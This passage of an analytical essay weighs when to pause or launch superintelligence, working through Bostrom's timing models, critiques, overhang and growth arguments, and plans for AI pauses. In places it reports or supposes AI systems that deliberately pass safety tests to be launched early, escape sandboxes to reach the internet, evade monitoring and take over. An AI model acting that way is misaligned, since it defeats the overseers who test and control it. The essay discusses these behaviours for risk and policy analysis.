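In his paper, Bostrom mostly favours much shorter waits, largely because he counts ordinary deaths as part of the hazard. He considers only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching today would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. The threshold depends heavily on how much the medicine extends life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers a successful launch that adds only 20 years to the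 average life, which lowers the threshold to 33%.

When people can choose the date, Bostrom's formula puts the best time to launch at the point where the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (about 0.07%). Because *m*₁ is so small, this is nearly Binder's rule with ordinary mortality in place of the chance of a global catastrophe. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is about 19%.

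The table gives some of the paper's results for other cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Fast progress soon finishes the safety work, while slow progress means people die waiting for little reduction in risk. A long wait makes sense between these extremes, when the risk is high and falls steadily but not quickly.

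Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. Adding a typical reluctance to gamble with one's life makes the best wait 4.4 years. If the risk instead falls by 10% a year, the best waits in the four versions are 9.4, 11.3, 6.7 and 8.4 years. The results are reasonably stable when safety research is going well, but depend mostly on assumptions about people's preferences when it is going badly.

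### A short pause once the system exists

So far we have assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate, but a constant rate is unlikely. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the actual system, run it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, then slower progress as researchers use up the easier ideas.

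He illustrates this with four stages. The last column below applies his rates to a system with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe when it first becomes available.

| Stage after AGI becomes available | Length | Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Fourth | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

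The risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months, but by only another six percentage points over the next five years, while people continue to die of other causes. If AGI were available today, the best pause would be under four months for a system with a 5% risk, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%.

Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the stages ends. Bostrom chose the stage lengths for illustration, so the pause lengths are only as reliable as his guesses about when progress will slow down. The general pattern, in which the first year is valuable and later time is worth much less, is easier to defend than a precise figure like "1.3 years".

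He sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk, now 50%, will fall by 5% a year until then. If a decision-maker could bring AGI forward as well as pause afterwards, the best choice under the model would be to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. With an initial risk of 80%, it would be best to wait the full five years and then pause for 2.2 more.

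The advice to hurry early on comes from counting ordinary deaths. Someone who cared only about human survival, and put the background hazard at 0.2% a year, would have little reason to give up five years in which the risk was falling by 5% a year. They would still agree with the advice to pause. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the date of AGI much, but the people in charge at the end may be able to choose how long to delay it.

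### If the world becomes more dangerous near the end

Bostrom thinks any sharp change in death rates just before superintelligence would probably be an increase. AI systems slightly short of AGI might help people make biological weapons, run swarms of armed drones or start a major war. They could also help with medicine, but new treatments need clinical trials and take years to reach most people.

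He calculates that if AGI is available now and has an 80% risk, the best pause is 6.3 years at today's death rate. The pause falls to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles and rises to 18 years if the rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old.

A successful defence against pandemics would therefore extend the best pause in both Bostrom's model and Binder's, if pandemics would otherwise have caused a large share of the deaths. Treatments for ageing would extend it further. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry no more risk of death than waiting about 10 years does now. When critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised alternatives such as longevity medicine, he agreed that progress on them would lengthen the best wait. He added that if people could somehow become safe both individually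 and as a civilization, developing AI much more slowly and cautiously would be better even for those alive now.

### Waiting for test results

A fixed pause is a crude plan if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's last model, the risk when AGI first becomes available is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the decision-maker either launches or keeps working.

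Testing can lengthen the pause or shorten it. In one scenario it extends the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5 and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety progress in the third stage is twice as fast, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both count as improvements in the model, because safe systems launch sooner and dangerous ones wait. In the first scenario, a system with a 1% risk waits 1.4 years on average and one with a 99% risk waits 8.9 years.

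These tests are weak, but a dangerous system in the model cannot pass them on purpose. A real system that suspects it is being tested, as Mythos 5.2 sometimes did, could deliberately produce the run of passes that would lead Bostrom's decision-maker to launch early. Bostrom also points out that testing has no value if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

### Objections to Bostrom

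In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of recklessness. He objects that Bostrom's paper counts only existing people and leaves out most of what those people care about. He himself cares about future generations, and he thinks almost anyone would be appalled to be offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, though he doesn't insist on asking everyone.

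Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he wouldn't endorse the paper's standpoint as the whole truth, but it could be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had argued that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a longer wait, but concern for elderly parents favours a shorter one. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had put off.

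On consent, he replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but a doctor can still set out the odds. He thinks one can likewise study the consequences of a launch without settling who ought to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but not of the comparison with surgery, because a patient who accepts a risky operation doesn't impose the risk on billions of other people.

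One reader tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. With a 20% initial risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is eight months, which gives each person a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations. They would then wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years. By Bostrom's formula, the longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

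Bostrom's short waits are right only for people who care about nothing beyond their own generation. Near the date that is best for existing people, waiting much longer harms them fairly little, so even slight concern for future generations changes the recommended wait from months to a decade. This result weakens the case for short waits more than a philosophical objection would.

Another objection concerns footnote 21, where Bostrom says the risk of doom can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The critic thinks most people would find the second option horrifying. Yet the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

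Bostrom replied that he never meant the 97% figure as an acceptable risk, only as the threshold for a launch to raise life expectancy, and that his later models add other considerations. He also said that actively killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are equal, and that some people object to such a lottery because its outcomes are unequal. The critic answered that the comparison works just as well at lower risks. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching at 32% is still optimal in Bostrom's basic model.

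Bostrom has good reason to treat the two deals differently. But his reply doesn't address the point about survivors, which comes from a consideration his paper deliberately leaves out. So his stages of safety progress are more useful for the question of final survival than the dates he gets from them.

### Estimates of what time buys

The rates of progress in these models are assumptions. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) instead estimates the chance of an AI takeover in several scenarios with different amounts of time for safety work.

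Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for slow, closely managed AI development. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on safety. In Plan D, the company's leadership gives little support, so a small team does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E has almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

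The plans differ in political will as well as time, so the difference in risk doesn't mean that each of the ten extra years cuts the risk by about 21%. A government that has agreed to a ten-year slowdown will probably also pay for research, insist on tests and stop a launch if the results are bad. A company in Plan E would do none of that. If a chip shortage gave it ten more years, it might use them to build more capable systems.

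Bostrom's stages give a rough idea of how much might be due to time and how much to will. Ten years of work at his rates would reduce a 75% risk to about 28%, still well above Greenblatt's 7% for Plan A. Worlds that can agree on Plan A may also be safer for other reasons, as Mowshowitz argued about worlds that stop before AGI. Time still matters, because a government with plenty of will but only a few weeks couldn't do ten years' research. But campaigners who win a delay without the will to use it should expect a much smaller reduction in risk than Greenblatt's figures seem to imply.

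*AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, describes a ten-year delay in detail. It is presented as what its authors think should happen, not as a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a verified slowdown, in which companies in several countries build up to superintelligence slowly. Larsen, one of the plan's proponents, told Axios that this stage should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

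In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes this as the least bad plan he knows of. The extra decade is for making AI systems safe, spreading their power widely and keeping the process reversible. Change would still feel fast, since in the interview's scenario the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s.

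That weakens one of Bostrom's reasons for haste, because people would not have to wait for superintelligence to get many of AI's benefits. If some of the new wealth went into medicine that reached people quickly, the death rate during the wait would fall too. But such an economy would also have very capable AI systems in use for ten years, and a large background hazard would undo much of the benefit.

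In Binder's model, if the later risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a ten-year wait gives 74% final survival when the yearly hazard during the wait is 1%. With a 5% hazard, final survival is slightly under 50%, no better than launching at once. On Greenblatt's figures, the same wait would be worthwhile even with the 5% hazard, since final survival would be 56% under Plan A and 25% under Plan E, assuming Plan E involved no wait. However, this comparison attributes to the delay all the benefits of the political will that comes with Plan A. For a decade of delay to help, people need to use it well and the early routes to catastrophe need to stay closed for the whole ten years.

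### A year now or a year later

A year of delay near the dangerous capability would probably reduce risk more than a year of delay today. Bostrom's stages again illustrate the difference. Suppose AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. Launching on the first possible day would carry a 39% risk. An extra year before AGI would lower that to 37%, while an extra year between AGI and the launch would lower it to 22%.

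Pausing late lowers the risk more than pausing early, but only for the first year or so. A second year of pausing would lower the risk only from 22% to about 19.5%, and after that a late year lowers it no more than an early one. So the numbers support saving some delay for the end, but not all of it if ten years are available.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* applies this reasoning to a company in Greenblatt's Plan C, with responsible leadership and a lead of one to twelve months. The roadmap advises the company to keep going until its AI systems can take over AI research and safety work, and then pause. By then, AI would be speeding up safety research more than at any earlier point, and researchers would be studying a system much closer to the one they are worried about. If AI makes safety research five times faster, a six-month pause at that point would yield two and a half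 years of work at today's pace, compared with six months of work from pausing now.

The advice to save a lead for later assumes that the company gets that far safely. If earlier systems are already likely to escape or take over, the company may never get to use the time it saved. The roadmap allows for this and other exceptions. A company with an unusually large lead has enough time to pause twice. If a company's rivals advance mainly by stealing its models, it loses very little of its lead by slowing down early, because they slow down too. The company should also keep part of its lead in reserve, since the AI systems that take over the research will need time to make their successors safe.

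According to the roadmap, an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome even if a company follows all of this, because a few months is not much time, however well the company uses it. Bostrom also favours a pause by the front-runner that ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months and that nobody is sure who is ahead. For a 50% risk, he prefers a pause of 1.3 years, which is longer than Greenblatt's Plan C provides. At his rates, a nine-month pause would reduce a 50% risk to about 31%, and a two-month pause would reduce it to about 41%.

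Longer pauses therefore need several companies or governments to act together. Häggström had criticised Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for insisting in an earlier essay that pushing ahead was the only option. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for global cooperation and for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. Two extra years would be more than any company now has by itself. If those years came after AGI was built but before it was launched, Bostrom's rates imply that most of the benefit would come in the first year.

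Late delay is also hard to arrange at short notice. Inspectors need to know where the data centres are, and governments need a way to check that rivals have really stopped training. The roadmap suggests using AI to develop better verification, which could turn a company's few months into a longer pause that others join. Diplomats can begin work on the treaty without waiting for AGI, and an early year spent on that could be worth more than its direct benefit to safety research.

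Whether a pause comes late depends on the route to catastrophe. A pause just before AI could take over the world may come years after AI became able to help someone make a pandemic. For the pandemic risk, an extra year is valuable before AI can give that help, when governments can still set up DNA checks and stockpile protective equipment, so a single pause timed for the takeover would come too late.

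## When extra time makes matters worse

Delay can raise the risk at launch, though the waiting rule assumes it can only lower that risk. While a careful developer holds back, chips get cheaper and rivals keep working, so the system that someone eventually launches may be more dangerous than the one the developer put off. Closing a single route, as the DNA checks do, avoids these problems because it doesn't slow AI development. But it can still raise the later risk if the safeguard helps somebody seize power or prevents an event that would have frightened people into acting.

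### Progress stored up during a pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose sets out the first problem in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the state of the art. She expects any realistic pause to stop the training of new models but not chip research, because consumer electronics and science use the same chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Developers could use all of this improvement, which researchers call a hardware overhang, as soon as the pause ended.

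A sudden jump is dangerous because it leaves little time to correct mistakes. When each system is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can test it, fix it and use it to help control its successor. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from scenarios in which abilities jump too fast for this. Governments could make the jump less sudden by lifting the pause gradually, but she doubts they would manage it. Countries outside the agreement would be catching up, and politicians would face growing pressure to end the pause quickly.

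Belrose's figures are for very long pauses. At the same rate, hardware improves by a factor of only about 1.4 during the 1.3-year pause that Bostrom's model recommends for a 50% risk. Belrose also points out that returns to computing power diminish sharply, which is one of her reasons for expecting gradual progress without a pause. If each noticeable step in ability takes ten times as much computing power, the sixteenfold gain from ten years of better chips amounts to 1.2 steps.

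Better algorithms could add much more. A rule that limited only the largest training runs would let researchers keep finding ways to train the same system with less computing power. If training became three times as efficient each year, algorithms and chips together would multiply effective computing power by about six over 1.3 years and, if the trend held that long, by nearly a million over ten years. So the size of the jump depends mostly on how long the pause lasts and whether it covers research.

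AI Impacts, a research group, looked for examples of overhang in other technologies and found none. One reader replied that AI may be different, because its progress may depend on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* answers that chips were in short supply even without a pause, and takes this as strong evidence that a pause wouldn't remove every obstacle to superintelligence at once. Developers would also need time to use up an overhang. A pause might also cover hardware. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* expects that a second-best pause, if campaigners had to accept one, would probably work through controls built into the chips.

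Waiting may be worthwhile even if it leads to a large jump. In the earlier example of a ten-year wait with a background hazard of 1% a year, safety research cut the launch risk from 50% to about 18%, and final survival was 74%, compared with 50% for launching at once. The wait would be worse than launching at once only if the overhang multiplied the remaining launch risk by more than 2.4.

That margin shrinks if safety research slows during a pause, as Belrose expects. She argues that researchers learn by testing their methods on strong models and seeing what goes wrong. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and she thinks the theoretical work they did instead achieved very little. If a pause slowed safety progress from 10% a year to 2%, the launch risk after ten years would still be 41%. An overhang that raised it by a tenth would then make the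 pause a mistake.

Her historical evidence is less worrying now than when she wrote. Researchers who paused today could study systems that make long plans and break into real companies, which nobody could do in 2019. They still couldn't test their methods on stronger systems, so a pause would probably help most in its first year or two.

### More developers, and less careful ones

A delay can backfire even without a sudden jump in AI abilities. If a dangerous system costs $10 billion to train today, perhaps three developers can afford it. If the cost falls by two thirds each year, the same system will cost about $120 million in four years, and many companies and governments could afford it.

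The newcomers may also be less careful. Belrose expects countries that don't join a pause to try to attract AI investment. The researchers who care least about safety would join laboratories there, perhaps working remotely. Others would set up illegal laboratories in the countries that had paused and rent computing power abroad. Enforcement would get harder each year as the necessary hardware became smaller and cheaper.

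A developer with a short lead has to weigh the safety work it could do during a pause against the risk that a rival overtakes it. For example, its system might have a 30% chance of causing catastrophe, which a pause would cut to 20%, while a careless rival's system has a 60% chance. If the first system launched determines the outcome, pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the rival has less than a 25% chance of overtaking during the pause.

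In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at OpenAI and Harvard, discusses several versions of a pause in AI development. If companies had to stop training new models but could keep selling old ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. Governments might race to do as much research as possible just below the legal limit. Barak also worries that a pause could entrench today's leading companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested a bomb.

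Belrose and Barak worry about opposite outcomes because they differ on who has to stop. A pause that applies only to the leader shrinks its lead, while a pause that applies to everyone preserves the lead but may also preserve the leader's power.

As training gets cheaper, more developers can build dangerous systems, even if nobody pauses. Their growing number counts against waiting only if an early launch by a careful developer would protect the world from the others. If an early launch wouldn't do that, the other developers would still arrive later, and humanity would face them having done less safety research.

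Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it without the developer's safeguards. Because these models are steadily improving, Barak concludes that companies won't always be able to keep dangerous biological advice from attackers. He sees a model's refusal to give that advice as a way to gain time for better defences, including early detection of new viruses, fast vaccines and checks on DNA orders. If open-weight models are a year behind the best private ones, refusals delay attackers by about a year.

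A pause by the leading companies alone could waste that year. Barak thinks defenders can often stay ahead if they have much more computing power than attackers and use it wisely. While the companies that supply the defenders paused, the models available to attackers would catch up.

### Faster growth and shorter exposure

Slowing down also exposes people for longer to any danger they already face. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines when this makes slower technological progress more dangerous overall.

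In their simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology a society has reached. Call that level *A*, the hazard at that level *δ*(*A*), and the speed of progress *s*. The time spent at each level is proportional to 1/*s*, so the total risk is

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/*s* d*A*,

and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is exp(−*X*). Doubling the speed halves the time at every level, and therefore halves *X*.

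Suppose the dangerous period lasts 20 years at the present pace, with a hazard of 1% a year, and the world is safe afterwards. Then *X* is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. At twice the pace, the period lasts ten years and the chance is 90%. If the hazard rises before it falls, people living through the acceleration will see each year become more dangerous and may conclude that progress is harming them, even though it is raising their chance of long-term survival.

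If the hazard never falls far enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Speeding up can still bring it forward, which is a loss to anyone who values delay for its own sake. Stopping progress altogether also makes catastrophe nearly certain in the long run, because even a small yearly hazard adds up over enough time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to the technology of 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower then, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

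Faster progress reduces total risk if the danger comes from the technology a society already has rather than from developing more, if that danger eventually falls towards zero, and if safety measures speed up along with everything else.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the last condition fails. To add numbers to their example, suppose technology pushes the hazard up in proportion to (1 + *t*)^0.5, where *t* is the time in years, while laws and safety tools push it down in proportion to (1 + *t*)^2. If the hazard starts at 10% a year, the chance of surviving forever is 82%. Now suppose technology speeds up and pushes the hazard up in proportion to (1 + *t*)^1.5, while laws and safety tools push it down at the same rate as before. The hazard added up over all time is then infinite, so catastrophe is certain. Treaties, court cases and vaccine trials are safeguards that might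 not speed up when AI research does.

The first condition matters even more for an AI takeover, which is closer to a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend the model by making the yearly hazard also depend on speed, in proportion to *s* raised to a power *ζ*. Total risk is then proportional to *s* raised to the power *ζ* − 1, so it falls with speed if *ζ* is below 1, stays the same if *ζ* is 1, and rises if *ζ* is above 1. The table applies this to the 20-year stretch.

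| Pace of progress | Yearly hazard | Length of the dangerous stretch | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 1% | 20 years | 82% |
| Doubled, hazard unchanged | 1% | 10 years | 90% |
| Doubled, hazard doubles | 2% | 10 years | 82% |
| Doubled, hazard triples | 3% | 10 years | 74% |

The last row is quite plausible for AI. Companies that build new systems twice as fast have half as long to test each one, and they may start on the next before they understand the previous one. Fast progress is less dangerous when one safeguard covers many experiments at once, as testing waste water for new diseases does, than when developers must repeat a safety test for every system.

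When Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) revised the paper, they wrote that the speed of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) takes this to mean that slowing down usually makes civilization less safe. But it also quotes a passage saying that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, the safest speed is finite. If that speed is above zero, stopping forever is not the safest choice, but AI development could now be either faster or slower than the safest speed.

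The benefit of speed may also be small compared with the risk from AI. In the numerical example from the 2024 version, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%. If the leap also added a little over one percentage point to the risk of a takeover, the gain would disappear.

Part of the case for growth rests on Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth would bring that spending forward, so people would face fewer years of risk even if each year were riskier at first. Discussing an earlier draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that it treats safety policy as one decision by the whole world, weighing consumption against danger. Competing AI companies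 don't decide that way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the safety spending may never come if AI systems' values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. They point out that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Checks on DNA orders are one such targeted measure. A general slowdown of AI is harder to judge, since it would also hold back medicine and safety tools that depend on AI.

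### Safeguards that open another route

Barak thinks the hardest conflict is between controlling AI and distributing it. Fear of misuse is a reason to restrict the best models to a few trusted parties, while fear that a few people will seize power is a reason to spread the models widely. He thinks both extremes are likely to end badly, and he is particularly worried about the concentration of power.

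The conflict appears in his "hot mess" scenario, where the American government responds to a terrorist attack by withholding new models from the public. Only the developers and the security services can use them. Attackers lose access to the strongest systems, so catastrophe through misuse becomes less likely, at least until open-weight models catch up.

The ban would also weaken the people who might resist a seizure of power. Barak points out that legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, and the ban would leave journalists and ordinary citizens without the best systems too. The security services would want models that refuse fewer orders. An AI system in a classified building has little information about events outside it, so even one with good values might not detect that it was helping with a coup.

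The takeover route may also become more likely. When millions of people use a model, some of them notice if it misbehaves. Barak argues that failures inside a closed organisation can stay hidden for longer, and that the uses left after the ban (national security and the development of new AI) are the riskiest.

The probabilities below are invented to show how these effects could combine. Final survival is the chance of surviving all three routes, assuming they are independent.

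| Who can use the best models | Misuse | Seizure of power by people | Takeover by AI | Final survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20% | 5% | 20% | 61% |
| Only government and developers | 5% | 15% | 25% | 61% |
| Everyone, with close monitoring | 10% | 6% | 20% | 68% |

The ban cuts the chance of a misuse catastrophe by three quarters but doesn't change the chance of eventual survival. An official responsible only for preventing terrorism would still consider it a great success.

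The last row is closest to what Barak wants. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model for an attack. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but trying is far more dangerous if the company might detect the attempt and expose the whole plan. To protect privacy, Barak would let AI systems do the monitoring, with strict rules about what they can report and no human access to the data.

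He adds that if a model is reliable enough for national security work or for training its successor, companies should be able to make it safe enough for the public. But a model used by a billion people gives attackers far more chances to find a weakness, and in biology one success might be enough. Companies also can't monitor people who run downloaded models at home, so the 10% in the table is believable only while downloadable models remain much less capable than monitored ones.

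A pause can create the same conflict. Belrose opposes even an effective worldwide pause, because she thinks the government needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Barak agrees that very intrusive inspections could concentrate power, but he was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040*, the ten-year plan from Kokotajlo's organisation, calls for complete openness about research and wide access to AI. Inspectors can monitor data centres without giving any one group sole use of the output, so enforcing a pause needn't have the effects of the ban.

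### Warnings that never come

People often prepare for a disaster only after they have seen a smaller one. If governments stop every minor AI disaster, voters may never become worried enough to demand protection from a major one. In the two-route story, stopping the pandemic in year 2 could leave people complacent about the takeover in year 8.

Some dangers give clearer warning than others. Barak contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow one to climate change, and warns that some AI risks may be more like climate change: gradual, spread out and politically disputed. A pandemic or a cyberattack would get attention at once, but humans might gradually lose influence without everyone ever recognizing it at the same time.

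The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 gives some evidence about what a warning achieves. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Since the attack, OpenAI has also been reviewing what its models have done elsewhere. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This review is the best evidence that the warning was useful, because OpenAI might not have looked for those incidents without it.

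The warning didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This led OpenAI to pause the training of its most capable models again, though the July attack may have made the company quicker to stop. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

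OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to start again. Three weeks after it resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

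The attack's influence on other companies is less clear. Anthropic cited incidents in cybersecurity testing when it raised its risk estimate in August, and it later delayed training its next model, also voluntarily. Amodei's call to pace the frontier appeared two months after the attack, but the timing alone doesn't show that the attack prompted it.

The American government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), calls the commitments voluntary but thinks they could gradually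 shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

The accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. The controls should ensure that models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That describes the July attack well, so the attack probably influenced this part of the accord. But it describes the September escape equally well, and it would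 be odd for a warning about danger to lead to an agreement to press ahead.

The attack led to repairs at the company responsible, and perhaps to some of the language in a voluntary agreement. Neither the pauses nor the agreement gave anyone outside the companies the power to stop a dangerous training run. A deadlier event might have produced stronger rules, but it might also have produced a hasty ban like the one in Barak's scenario, which leads to a secret arms race and tempts one side to strike first.

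Letting a small disaster happen for the sake of the political response would improve the odds of survival only if governments were likely enough to respond well. In the example where route B has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe, suppose a small disaster would lead either to good reforms, which cut that chance to 50%, or to panic and secrecy, which raise it to 75%. Allowing the disaster then improves the overall chance of survival only if good reforms are more than 60% likely. If there is also a 5% chance that the small disaster grows into a catastrophe, good reforms have to be more than 68% likely. Nothing about the events of 2026 suggests that anyone can predict political reactions with that much confidence, and the calculation also leaves out the people the small disaster would kill.

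The choice it describes is also false, because a warning doesn't require a successful attack. A government that foils an AI-assisted pandemic can publish the plan and show how close the attackers came. OpenAI's September exercise, a deliberate test, revealed routes to the live internet. A foiled attack may frighten people less than a real one, but it gives reformers much of the same evidence, and the intended victims survive. Officials who let the attack go ahead would be sacrificing those people to persuade everyone else. If the public found out, it would have good reason not to trust those officials with the new powers the reforms required.

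## How timing changes what to work on

An hour of work on the pandemic route in year 1 may be worth much more or much less than an hour on the takeover route in year 7, even if the two dangers are equally large. Ord (2014) set out the main reasons why the date matters in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*.

One reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers, so early work is often badly aimed. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by starting later, when she knew more.

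Four other effects favour starting early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should change course soon, because the mistake does more harm the longer it lasts. Skills and well-run organisations are useful for longer if people build them early. Recruitment compounds, since recruits recruit others, and an early hour spent on it could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has stages that can't overlap, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding researchers at the last minute doesn't help much. Ord was least certain about this last effect.

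He thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early recruitment or course-setting could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended a decade of mostly general work, followed by more research on particular dangers. In a survey he cited, the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of existing by 2040, so most of the risk seemed to be 25 to 35 years away.

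By that schedule, now is the time for specific research. In January 2026, an EA Forum moderator asked whether the decade's resources had been well spent. One reader answered that more should have gone to recruitment and less to research, because the movement still lacks the talent and influence it needs. That is only one opinion, but it fits Ord's advice.

His advice assumes that most of the risk is decades away. Recruiting people for later does nothing to reduce any risk that might arrive much sooner.

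### Early AI or later AI

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built a model of this problem. He compared two scenarios, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value *v* of a little extra work on a scenario is the chance *p* of facing it, multiplied by the chance *m* that the extra work solves the problem:

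*v* = *p* × *m*.

To estimate *m*, he assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that case, going from 10 to 20 years of research is about as likely to produce a solution as going from 100 to 200. One extra year is then ten times as valuable when the total is 10 as when it is 100. In general, *m* is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work people will have done on the problem before they need the answer.

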